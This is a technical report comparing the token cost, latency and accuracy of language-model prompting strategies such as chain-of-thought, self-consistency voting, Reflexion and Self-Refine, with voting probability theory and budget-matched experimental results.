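# Cost and quality of prompting strategies for language models: zero-shot, chain-of-thought, self-consistency and Reflexion compared

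## The four strategies and how their cost is counted

A large language model is a program that continues text. A prompting strategy is a procedure for getting an answer from such a model without changing the model. It specifies what text to send, how many times to send it, and what to do with the replies. The simplest strategy asks for the answer directly. Others have the model write out its reasoning first, ask it the same question several times and keep the most common answer, or have it review a failed attempt and try again. From 2022 onwards, researchers reported that each of these was more accurate than a plain question, mostly in arithmetic and programming. But each also makes the model write more text, and often read more, which increases the cost and waiting time for whoever runs it.

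A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the software picks among them. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt gives nearly the same output each time. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable tokens, so repeated runs differ. The complete output of one run is called a sample.

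The generator is the model that writes the output, as distinct from any model that grades it. A reasoning model is a generator trained to write a long internal chain of thought before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for one. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or ranks texts in place of human raters. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as a judge and reported correlations of 68 to 82% with human preferences on three writing tasks. A judge's tokens count toward a strategy's cost if the judge has to approve each attempt before the procedure can stop, but not if researchers use it only to grade the experiment.

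### Zero-shot and chain-of-thought

In this report, zero-shot prompting means giving a plain instruction with no worked examples and no request to reason first. An example is "Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve pens cost? Reply with the amount only." The generator makes one call and returns a few tokens.

Chain-of-thought prompting (CoT) makes the model write intermediate steps before its answer. Few-shot CoT puts solved problems, with their working, before the new question: "Five boxes hold four eggs each. 5 × 4 = 20. The answer is 20." Zero-shot CoT leaves out the examples and changes the instruction: "Work through this step by step, then give the amount on the last line." Both versions normally still need one call, but the call is longer.

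This can help because every token a model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one, so a subtotal already on the page is available to the step that follows. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested some rival explanations on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The model got 6.5% correct when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, and 14.3% when they also showed the working. When it wrote a row of dots instead of working, accuracy was 6.4%, so extra length alone did not help. Accuracy was 6.1% when the working came after the answer, which suggests that the steps help only if they come first.

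The best-known result in "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" comes from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Eight worked examples raised its GSM8K accuracy from 17.9% to 56.9%. The baseline prompt also included examples, but with answers only, which makes it somewhat stronger than a zero-shot question. The gain depended on model size and problem difficulty. Accuracy fell from 4.9% to 4.1% for PaLM with 8 billion parameters, and on problems that need a single operation the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the working.

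Kojima, Gu and colleagues then showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the examples were mostly unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set. Eight worked examples brought the same model to 48.7% on GSM8K, eight points higher, but they had to be sent with every question. The original method took two calls. The first produced the reasoning, and the second sent it back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to extract a number. Current models usually need only one call, because they follow an instruction about where to put the answer.

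### Self-consistency

Self-consistency draws several independent samples for one prompt and returns the most common answer. It can use the step-by-step prompt above unchanged, but it needs a temperature above 0 and N calls, one per sample. If five runs on the pens question end in £8, £8, £24, £8 and £6, the program returns £8. Formally, it picks the answer *a* that maximises Σ 1(*aᵢ* = *a*), where *aᵢ* is the final answer of sample *i* and the indicator is 1 when the two match. The program compares only the final answers and discards the reasoning that led to them.

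*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency on the intuition that several lines of reasoning can reach the correct answer, while mistaken ones tend to give different answers. In one example, a 60-mile bicycle trip includes a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding subtracted only the first 20 miles and gave 40 miles as the distance between the stops. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, by different arithmetic.

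Taking a majority vote over 40 samples at temperature 0.7 raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% for a single greedy chain to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the output gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count. Forty samples take a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10, which captured most of the gain in most of their tests.

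Self-consistency requires answers that a program can compare for equality. Two essays on the same subject almost never match exactly, so the nearest equivalent for prose is draft synthesis, in which a model merges several drafts into one text.

### Reflexion and Self-Refine

Reflexion has a model retry a task with written notes on its earlier failures in the prompt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among three roles, which the same model can fill. An actor makes an attempt, and an evaluator scores it, often only as pass or fail. If the attempt fails, a self-reflection step reads the attempt and the score and writes a short note on what went wrong, which is added to the prompt for the next attempt. This repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the user's retry limit is reached. The memory holds at most one to three notes so that the prompt stays short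 enough for the model to read.

For example, the first prompt might be an ordinary request such as "Write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers." The code fails a test with four numbers, so the second prompt says something like "This test failed. Explain briefly what went wrong." The model might reply that the code returned the upper of the two middle values instead of their average. The third prompt repeats the task with that explanation attached. If the tests now pass, the run has used three model calls, plus the compute used to run the tests.

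The tests matter because Reflexion was built around feedback that the generator could not produce through further reasoning. In the programming experiments, the model wrote up to six unit tests (small checks that run the code on a known input), and an interpreter or compiler ran them. In AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks, a hand-written rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action to no effect or had used more than 30 actions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the evaluator compared each attempt with the correct answer. Shinn and colleagues also tried a language model as evaluator, but most of the main results came from the other kinds of feedback.

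Reflexion improved performance by 22 percentage points on AlfWorld over 12 trials and by 20 points on HotpotQA. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0%. The AlfWorld comparison is fairer than many because the baseline also had retries, only without the reflections. That baseline stopped improving after six or seven trials. On MBPP, another set of Python tasks, Reflexion lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1% because the model's own tests were unreliable. A program that passes these tests ends the loop even if it is wrong, and 16.3% of the MBPP programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

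An ablation of Reflexion on 50 hard Rust problems measured the effects of tests and written reflections separately. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of the problems, and with both tests and reflections it solved 68%. With tests but no reflections it still solved 60%. With reflections but no tests it solved only 52%, because the model kept editing programs that were already right.

Many later users of Reflexion dropped the outside signal and had the model evaluate its own answers, with a prompt such as "Is your final answer correct?" *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) traces how the idea spread from sequential decisions to general problem solving, where there is often nothing to run, and observes that asking a model to reconsider its own text supplies no new information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of evaluation.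 When the correct answer determined whether to stop, GPT-4 rose from 49% to 59% on 100 HotpotQA questions, partly because an evaluator that knows the right answer never lets the model change a correct one. When the model decided for itself, it scored 43% after two rounds. A hundred questions is a small sample, but on GSM8K the same self-judged procedure lowered GPT-4's score from 95.5% to 89.0%. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) of papers up to May 2024, found that correction worked where reliable outside feedback existed, and that no study had shown it working on general tasks with feedback from the prompted model alone. A result for "Reflexion" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the feedback came from.

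Self-Refine is a related loop in which the model criticises and rewrites its own output for a set number of rounds, or until it finds nothing more to fix. It needs no tests or verdict. Madaan and colleagues aimed it largely at tasks such as dialogue and code readability, where output can be better or worse in many small ways. Three rounds take seven calls: one for the draft, three for critiques and three for rewrites.

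The call count for self-judged Reflexion is less predictable because the loop stops when the model approves its own answer. Each retry takes a verdict, a reflection and a new attempt, so a limit of three retries allows up to ten calls. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran it on small open Qwen2.5 models. The model with 1.5 billion parameters approved its first answer on every question, so each run was one chain of thought plus a verdict. The model with 3 billion parameters stopped after its first answer on 77% of GSM8K problems but on only 31% of harder competition problems. On the competition problems, it wrote an average of 2,592 tokens per question, against 550 for a single chain.

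The first reported gains all came from models that have long been surpassed: PaLM, text-davinci-002 and the 2023 version of GPT-4. Little room for improvement remains on the benchmarks used to test them. In Mirzaei's runs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a small fraction of PaLM's size, answered 90.1% of GSM8K questions correctly with one sample. Its headroom, the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%, was under ten points, so no strategy could have repeated PaLM's 39-point jump there.

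### What a call costs

Providers of language models charge by the token, usually with separate rates for what the model reads and what it writes. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, wrote the cost of answering a question as

c = a1 × input tokens + a2 × output tokens

where a1 and a2 are the provider's prices. In 2024 they could still remark that many providers charged the same for both. Now output usually costs several times as much as input. The difference follows from how the hardware works. All the tokens of a prompt are known in advance, so the model can process them together in one pass. Output tokens come one at a time, and each needs a fresh pass in which the machine has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again.

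A reasoning model's hidden tokens are generated in the same way as visible ones and use the same hardware, so providers bill them as output even when the user sees only a summary or nothing at all. The label "zero-shot" can therefore be misleading for reasoning models, because it describes the prompt and not how much the model writes. A one-line question may produce thousands of billable tokens.

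The strategies differ in how much input the user pays for. Models keep no memory between calls, so the user's program must resend anything a later step depends on, and the provider counts it again. Self-consistency sends only the question. If the provider accepts one request for N outputs, it may bill the prompt once; if the program sends N separate requests, the user pays for the prompt N times. Reflexion resends the question at every step, along with the attempt under review and the notes from earlier rounds, both of which the user has already paid for once as output.

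Self-Refine keeps every earlier draft and critique in the prompt. If the question has *p* tokens and each round adds *d* tokens of draft and critique, the rewriting calls over *n* rounds use *np* + *dn*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds, from 6*d* for three rounds to 21*d* for six. Reflexion's cap on stored notes prevents this growth, though each round still processes some earlier text again. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the extra cost but doesn't eliminate it.

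### Waiting time

Latency is the time from sending a request to having the finished output. For a single call, it is the time to process the prompt, which is normally short, plus the number of output tokens divided by the generation speed.

The samples in self-consistency don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, and the user waits only for the slowest. Suppose five chains are 240, 270, 290, 310 and 390 tokens long, and the model writes each at 50 tokens a second. The vote can happen after 7.8 seconds, whereas generating all 1,500 tokens in sequence would take 30 seconds. In Reflexion and Self-Refine, each step must wait for the previous one to finish, so the total time is the sum of all the steps, plus the time for any tests the program runs.

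This advantage depends on having enough hardware. On a server with no graphics processor, Mirzaei's smallest model generated 57.8 tokens a second for one request and about 300 a second in total for 32 simultaneous requests. Total output rose about fivefold, but each request slowed to roughly nine tokens a second. Users will notice this slowdown on a single machine, but seldom when they rent capacity from a large provider.

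### A worked example

In this example, the prompt is 500 tokens long, a direct answer is 100 tokens, and a chain of thought, including its answer, is 300 tokens. An input token costs 1 unit and an output token costs 5.

Zero-shot costs 500 units for the prompt plus 5 × 100 for the output, or 1,000 units in total. Chain-of-thought (CoT) costs 500 + 5 × 300 = 2,000 units, which is twice as much for three times the output, because the prompt is the same. Five CoT samples cost 500 + 5 × 1,500 = 8,000 units if the provider bills the prompt once, and 2,500 + 7,500 = 10,000 if it bills the prompt for each sample.

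For Reflexion, we also assume that the model judges its own attempts and rejects the first two, with 30 tokens for each verdict and 100 for each reflection. On each retry, the model reads the prompt and the stored reflections, but not the old attempts. It doesn't judge the second retry, which is the last one allowed. The sums below leave out the short instructions for each step, which would add little more than a hundred units in all.

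| Call | What the model reads | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First attempt | Prompt | 500 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Verdict | Prompt, first attempt | 800 | 30 | 950 |
| Reflection | Prompt, first attempt, verdict | 830 | 100 | 1,330 |
| First retry | Prompt, first reflection | 600 | 300 | 2,100 |
| Verdict | Prompt, first retry | 800 | 30 | 950 |
| Reflection | Prompt, first retry, verdict, first reflection | 930 | 100 | 1,430 |
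| Second retry | Prompt, both reflections | 700 | 300 | 2,200 |
| Total | | 5,160 | 1,160 | 10,960 |

The run costs nearly eleven times as much as the direct answer. Of the 5,160 input tokens, 3,000 are repeats of the prompt and 1,660 are the model's own earlier output. A program that sends the whole transcript in every call, as many simple implementations do, would use 12,710. Replacing the two verdicts with an outside test that returns a 30-token error message lowers the cost to 9,060 if the tests already exist. If the model has to write them, the saving is smaller.

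At 50 tokens a second, Reflexion's 1,160 output tokens take about 23 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for a single chain. If a reasoning model generates 2,000 hidden tokens before its 100-token answer to a zero-shot prompt, that one call costs 500 + 5 × 2,100 = 11,000 units, slightly more than the whole Reflexion run.

Mirzaei counted only generated tokens, because that measure depends least on deployment details such as how prompts are cached or batched. He added that a ranking by money would be much the same, since output dominates a commercial bill. That is fair for short mathematics questions and independent samples, but in this example input makes up 47% of Reflexion's cost, against 6% for five samples that share a prompt. The number of CoT samples that match the Reflexion run's budget therefore depends on the measure. It is about four by output tokens alone, and seven by money if the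 samples share a prompt. Wang, Jain and colleagues preferred the sum of input and output tokens, which raises the number to nineteen, again with the shared prompt counted once.

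## What probability theory predicts for voting

A short calculation predicts how the accuracy of self-consistency should change with the number of samples, N. It assumes that samples are independent and uses one quantity for each question, the probability *p* that a single sample gives the right answer. This *p* depends on the model and the prompt as well as the question, and it varies a lot within a test. A model that scores 72% overall may have *p* near 1 on some questions and near 0 on others.

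### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, such as yes and no, and N is odd, so the vote can't tie. The vote is right when more than half of the samples are right. The probability of exactly *k* right samples is C(N, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, where C(N, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the N they are. The probability that the vote is right adds up the cases with a majority:

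P(N) = Σ C(N, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (N + 1)/2 to N

If each sample is right with probability *p* = 0.6, all three of three samples are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time, rising to 68.3% with five samples. With *p* = 0.4, the vote is right 35.2% of the time with three samples and 31.7% with five, both worse than the 40% from a single sample, because voting raises the chance of returning the more likely answer even when that answer is wrong.

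This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785 and originally described people voting on a verdict. Wang, Jain and colleagues applied the same binomial model to language models and pointed out that the speed of the change depends on how far *p* is from one half. Two extra samples can reverse a vote only if the current lead is a single vote. Working through those cases gives the size of each step:

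P(N + 2) − P(N) = C(N, *m*) [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ (2*p* − 1), where *m* = (N + 1)/2

The last factor is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. The factor in square brackets is largest at *p* = 0.5, so when *p* is near one half, the vote's accuracy keeps changing with added samples long after it has levelled off for other questions. With nine samples, the vote is right 99.9% of the time for *p* = 0.9, 73.3% for *p* = 0.6 and 62.1% for *p* = 0.55.

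### Many possible answers

Most questions allow more than two answers, and self-consistency returns the most common one even if it has less than half the votes. Voting can therefore work even when *p* is one half or less, as long as the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer.

Suppose the right answer has probability 0.4, so a single sample is right 40% of the time. If six wrong answers have probability 0.1 each and the program breaks ties at random, the vote is right 47.2% of the time with three samples, 59.6% with five and 73.7% with nine, and the figure approaches 100% as N grows. If one wrong answer has the whole 0.6 instead, this is the two-answer case again, and accuracy with nine samples falls to 26.7%, 47 points lower than with six wrong answers.

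Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, take a stored pool of 20 answers, eight of them right, and draw nine at random for a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. A log that records only whether each sample was right is therefore not enough to work out how well voting would have worked.

In real data, the correct answer is often the most common one without getting more than half the votes. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. The correct answer had more than half the votes on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%. Gui and colleagues found a smaller difference with newer reasoning models. Across 104 combinations of model and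 task, nine-vote accuracy exceeded the share of votes in which the correct answer had an outright majority by a median of 5.8 percentage points. The binomial formula therefore tends to underestimate the accuracy of voting on questions with many possible answers.

How many samples does the right answer need if it is the most likely one? Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a bound. If there are *M* possible answers, the right one has probability *p*, and the likeliest wrong one has probability *q*, then the chance that the vote is wrong is at most

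(*M* − 1) [1 − (√*p* − √*q*)²]ᴺ

In the example with six wrong answers, the term in square brackets is 0.9, so 60 samples guarantee an error rate of at most about 1.1%. The bound is loose for small N (at nine samples it is above 1 and therefore uninformative), but it shows that the error rate shrinks exponentially as N grows. When a wrong answer is the most likely, a matching bound shows that the chance of a right answer shrinks exponentially.

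### Why accuracy levels off

A test set mixes questions with different values of *p*, and its accuracy is the average over all of them. For example, a set of two-answer questions might have *p* = 0.9 for 60% of the questions, *p* = 0.6 for 20% and *p* = 0.3 for 20%. The last column of the table shows the number of extra calls per extra correct answer, relative to the row above.

| N | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.3 | Whole set | Extra calls per extra correct answer |
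| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 72.0% | |
| 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% | 21.6% | 75.6% | 56 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% | 16.3% | 76.4% | 250 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 71.0% | 12.6% | 76.6% | 1,235 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 73.3% | 9.9% | 76.6% | about 6,600 |
| 21 | 100.0% | 82.6% | 2.6% | 77.0% | about 2,700 |

Accuracy can never pass 80%, because with enough samples voting gets every question in the first two groups right and every question in the third group wrong. Most of the early gain comes from the easiest questions. With five samples, the *p* = 0.9 group adds 5.49 points to accuracy and the *p* = 0.6 group adds 1.65, while the *p* = 0.3 group subtracts 2.74.

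The curve is almost flat from 7 to 11 samples. The losses on the *p* = 0.3 questions slightly exceed the gains on the *p* = 0.6 questions, and only small gains on the *p* = 0.9 questions keep the total rising. The total then rises a little faster, once accuracy on the *p* = 0.3 questions has little further to fall. Reaching 79% would take about 65 samples.

The overall score of 72% is not enough to predict these results. If every question had *p* = 0.72, five votes would give 86.2%, nearly ten points more than the mixed set reaches. If the model were always right on 72% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting would add nothing. Wang, Jain and colleagues made the same point by spreading *p* over a continuous range (a beta distribution). The average then rises smoothly with more votes and levels off below 100%, much like the curves in their experiments.

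Measured curves do flatten in this way. Bay and Yearick used logs with 10,000 samples per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A single sample was right 77% of the time and the vote levelled off at 87%, although the right answer appeared at least once for almost every question. On MATH-500, the one-billion-parameter model rose from about 27% with one sample to 45% with about 64, then hardly changed with more. Gui and colleagues found that going from 9 to 17 votes added between 0.19 and 0.56 points for recent reasoning models on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

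### When an extra correct answer is worth its price

In the mixed set, taking five samples per question instead of one adds four calls and raises accuracy by 4.4 points. Each additional correct answer therefore requires 4 ÷ 0.044, or about 91, extra calls. If a call costs 0.2 pence, that is about 18 pence, which is cheap for checking a tax return but expensive for tagging holiday photos.

Let *V* be the difference in value between a correct answer and a wrong one, including any harm the wrong one does. Let A be accuracy and C the cost per question. Voting with N samples pays for itself if

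*V* × (A(N) − A(1)) > C(N) − C(1)

The figure of 91 holds only if every call costs the same. With the prices from the worked example in the previous section, a single chain of thought costs 2,000 units and five chains that share a prompt cost 8,000. The added cost is 6,000 units, so an extra correct answer costs about 136,000 units, the price of 68 single calls.

The rule should also hold for the last samples added, not only for the whole batch. Suppose an additional correct answer is worth 150 calls. Going from one sample to five meets the rule, because it takes an average of 91 calls per additional correct answer. But going from three samples to five takes 250, so three is the better choice. The overall average is still below 150 because the first two extra samples add many more correct answers than the last two.

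Li and Long show on real outputs that the best procedure depends on how much weight is given to token use. They compared seven procedures for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, scoring each by an upper bound on its error rate plus λ times an upper bound on its token use. With λ = 0, which ignores token use, the best procedure was a vote over 17 samples. At intermediate values of λ it was a rule that stops sampling early, and with λ = 1 it was a single sample.

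### Accuracy that rises and then falls

More samples never lowered the total in the mixed set, but they can lower accuracy. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) showed this with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. One test used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking set, which the model had to label "refuted", "supported", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence". Accuracy rose and then fell as N increased from 2 to 1,000.

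Chen and colleagues explained this by dividing the questions into easy ones, which the vote gets right as the number of votes, N, grows without limit, and hard ones, which it gets wrong. For one AVeriTeC claim, the model chose the right verdict 67% of the time, so more votes helped. For another, it chose the right verdict 34% of the time and "not enough evidence" 56% of the time, so more votes made the wrong verdict nearly certain. On a set of high-school physics questions, they classed 53% as easy and 47% as hard.

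A mixture of easy and hard questions doesn't always produce a peak. Consider two-answer questions again, with a fraction α that have *p* = *p*₁, above one half, and the rest with *p* = *p*₂, below it. By the step formula, going from N to N + 2 samples changes accuracy by

C(N, *m*) { α [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]ᵐ (2*p*₁ − 1) − (1 − α) [*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]ᵐ (1 − 2*p*₂) }

The first term is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on hard ones. Accuracy rises and then falls if the gain is larger at first but shrinks faster. It shrinks faster when *p*₁ is further from one half than *p*₂, which is the same as *p*₁ + *p*₂ > 1. The gain is larger at first if there are enough easy questions, meaning that α *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)(2*p*₁ − 1) is greater than (1 − α) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)(1 − 2*p*₂). (The theorem in the paper has this second inequality the wrong way round, but the recurrence in its proof gives the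 version here.)

For example, let 60% of the questions have *p* = 0.85 and 40% have *p* = 0.4. Accuracy is 67.0% with one sample, 70.4% with three, 71.1% with five and 70.9% with seven. By 21 samples it is back to 67.0%, and it keeps falling towards 60%. The easy questions are almost all right after a few votes, so from then on the only thing more votes can do is turn the remaining correct answers on hard questions into wrong ones. Chen and colleagues also derived the best number of samples for this kind of set:

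N* = 2 log[α(2*p*₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2*p*₂))] / log[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]

Here it gives 5.2, which rounds to five. In the earlier three-group set, accuracy drifted upwards at large N because the questions closest to an even split had *p* = 0.6.

Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise. If 40% of the questions have *p* = 0.65 and 60% have *p* = 0.1, accuracy drops from 32.0% with one sample to 30.4% with three, then climbs towards 40% as more samples are added. A developer who tried only three samples would wrongly conclude that voting doesn't work on this set.

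Chen and colleagues left the cost of calls out of their analysis. Their best N maximises accuracy, so it is an upper limit on the number of calls worth paying for. The break-even rule will usually give a smaller number.

### Where real samples depart from the model

The formulas assume that a program can tell which answers are the same. On outputs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for MATH-500, Gui and colleagues compared a mathematical checker with a simpler program that kept only the last boxed expression. The simpler program found no usable answer in 36.5% of the outputs, and nine-vote accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 54.9% using the checker. Counting all unusable outputs as one shared wrong answer, instead of ignoring them, also changed accuracy by up to 49 points on some older models' outputs.

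Repeated samples for a given question behave much like independent draws from one fixed distribution. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of 256 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.8 and found that a problem's success rate hardly varied between sessions beyond ordinary sampling noise. The estimated correlation was 0.0007.

The larger problem is that wrong answers often repeat, whereas self-consistency relies on them being scattered. In the bicycle problem from the previous section, any chain of thought that overlooks the second stop will arrive at 40 miles, however it words the arithmetic. Condorcet imagined jurors who erred for separate reasons, but here every vote comes from the same model, which tends to repeat its mistakes. In Bay and Yearick's MATH-500 data, the 256 answers to a typical problem were only about as varied as 13 equally common answers would be. Training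 a model to reason longer doesn't necessarily help, since Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that wrong answers matched each other more often when a reasoning mode was switched on.

One wrong answer therefore often takes most of the remaining probability. Li and Long took nine samples per problem on MATH-500. With GPT-4.1 mini, a wrong answer got more votes than the right one 28.4% of the time, and with Qwen2.5-7B this happened 27.2% of the time. For each model, this includes the 6.6% of all problems on which the right answer appeared among the nine samples but lost.

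Strong agreement among samples means another vote would probably return the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong. To estimate how much voting will help, or how many samples to draw, a developer needs a set of questions with known answers and a record of every answer the model gave, including the wrong ones.

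## Experiments that give every strategy the same budget

Voting over repeated samples, as in self-consistency, raises accuracy on many tests without changing how the model reasons. A strategy that uses five or ten times as many tokens as a single chain of thought may therefore be more accurate even if its central idea, such as criticism or reflection, contributes nothing. A fair test compares the strategy with self-consistency when both use the same number of tokens.

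Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But the debate used nine responses per question, and a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. A vote over three scored 82.5%, almost as high as the debate.

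### Twenty queries or 10,000 tokens

In 2024, Wang, Jain and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to seven strategies and five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested self-consistency, debate, Reflexion and four others. Plan-and-Solve makes the model plan first, and Least-to-Most makes it break up the problem first. Progressive Hints feeds earlier answers back as hints. Tree of Thoughts searches over partial solutions and has the model score each one. The main tests used 100 questions from each of five datasets: three in mathematics, one of commonsense multiple-choice questions, and HotpotQA.

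The budget was 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question, counting input and output. Twenty queries allow 20 votes, a three-round debate among six copies of the model (18 queries), or ten Reflexion attempts with nine reflections between them (19 queries).

Self-consistency usually performed best. On HotpotQA, however, it did about as well as the others, and voting over Plan-and-Solve samples did better. Debate starts with six independent answers, so its curve matched self-consistency's for the first six queries. After that, the answers became less varied with each round and the gains shrank, while each round used more of the budget because each copy of the model had more text to process. Reflexion did worse than both self-consistency and debate, and its accuracy could fall as its budget grew.

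In one case, Tree of Thoughts beat self-consistency by a wide margin even at equal cost. This was with GPT-4 on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, but with GPT-3.5 it lost by a wide margin. Tree of Thoughts was also expensive. Running it on 100 puzzles cost $159.87 and gave 76% accuracy when GPT-4 both proposed and scored the steps. Using GPT-3.5 to score them cut the cost to $33.53 and lowered accuracy only to 72%.

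Reflexion's weak point was deciding when to stop. In a test with GPT-4 on competition mathematics, Reflexion easily beat self-consistency if the correct answer determined when it stopped. If GPT-4's own judgment determined this instead, Reflexion did worse than a vote over its own attempts. Wang, Jain and colleagues also measured how accurate that judgment was. On GSM8K, GPT-4 approved 99.2% of its correct answers but rejected only 15.6% of its wrong ones. Across the five datasets, the share of wrong answers it rejected ranged from 2.9% on HotpotQA to 46.1% on MATH. A loop that ends when the model approves its answer will therefore usually end on the first attempt, whether or not the answer is correct.

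These results came from 100 questions per dataset, without confidence intervals or significance tests, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

### A replication with confidence intervals

Mirzaei repeated the comparison in 2026 with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. He tested seven methods: a single greedy chain of thought, Plan-and-Solve, Self-Refine, Reflexion, a forced version of Reflexion that always retries, debate, and best-of-8, in which the model draws eight samples and picks one. He ran all seven on the two smaller models and four on the largest, which makes 36 comparisons. No method had access to the correct answers.

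To build the baseline, Mirzaei had each model write 16 independent chains per question at temperature 0.7. For each of eight vote counts N, from 1 to 16, he drew N of those chains at random, took the majority answer and added up the chains' tokens. He repeated this 200 times for each N and averaged the results, which gave a curve of accuracy against token use. He then compared each method with the point on the curve at that method's average token use, interpolating linearly between neighbouring values of N.

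For example, Self-Refine on the 1.5B model used an average of 1,784 tokens per GSM8K question, about as many as six sampled chains. It scored 72.0%, which is 6.3 points below the curve's 78.3% at the same number of tokens. The usual comparison is with a single sampled chain, which scored 70.1%, and this makes Self-Refine seem to help slightly.

The table gives this difference in percentage points for every comparison. Bold marks results that were reliably worse than the baseline after a correction for the number of methods tested in the same row.

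| Model and test | Chain of thought | Plan-and-Solve | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-8 | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.9 | −0.1 | −6.3 | +3.9 | −5.0 | **−7.7** | −5.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | +3.2 | −0.2 | −6.3 | +1.7 | **−9.0** | **−8.1** | −5.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −1.1 | −1.7 | **−4.7** | −1.4 | **−5.3** | −4.9 | −2.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | +5.7 | +4.9 | −5.1 | −1.5 | −4.2 | **−14.1** | −2.4 |
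| 7B, GSM8K | −1.5 | | **−3.6** | | **−5.5** | −2.6 | |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −1.2 | | **−6.3** | | **−10.1** | −2.4 | |

No method reliably beat repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons, and ten results were reliably worse. With a stricter correction across all 36, only two of these ten losses remain: best-of-8 with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model, both on MATH-500. All ten came from Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-8, the methods in which the model always judges or rewrites its own output. These three scored below the baseline in all 18 of their comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would give, because results in the same row share their questions and baseline.

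The 95% confidence intervals extend 2.5 to 6.3 points on either side of these figures, so some of the methods could have a real benefit of a few points that the experiment was too small to detect.

Self-Refine matched the accuracy of a single greedy chain in five of the six settings and scored 2.6 points lower in the sixth. But it used about five to six times as many tokens, which would have been enough for several more self-consistency votes.

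Mirzaei's limit of 1,024 tokens per call favoured voting on MATH-500. It cut off some long solutions before they reached an answer, and a vote can still be right after losing a few samples, whereas a method with one final answer fails if that answer is cut off. He therefore repeated the analysis using only the questions that every method had answered, which for the 7B model was 109 of 150. Self-Refine's loss shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Best-of-8 went from 2.4 points below the baseline to 2.7 points above it, a significant gain. These questions tend to be shorter and easier, so this isn't clearly a better test, but the changes make the MATH-500 results less secure than those on GSM8K, where every response contained a usable answer.

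### Judging against counting

Mirzaei also took the eight samples from best-of-8 and selected the most common answer instead of asking the model to choose. Because both methods use the same samples, the comparison doesn't depend on matching their budgets.

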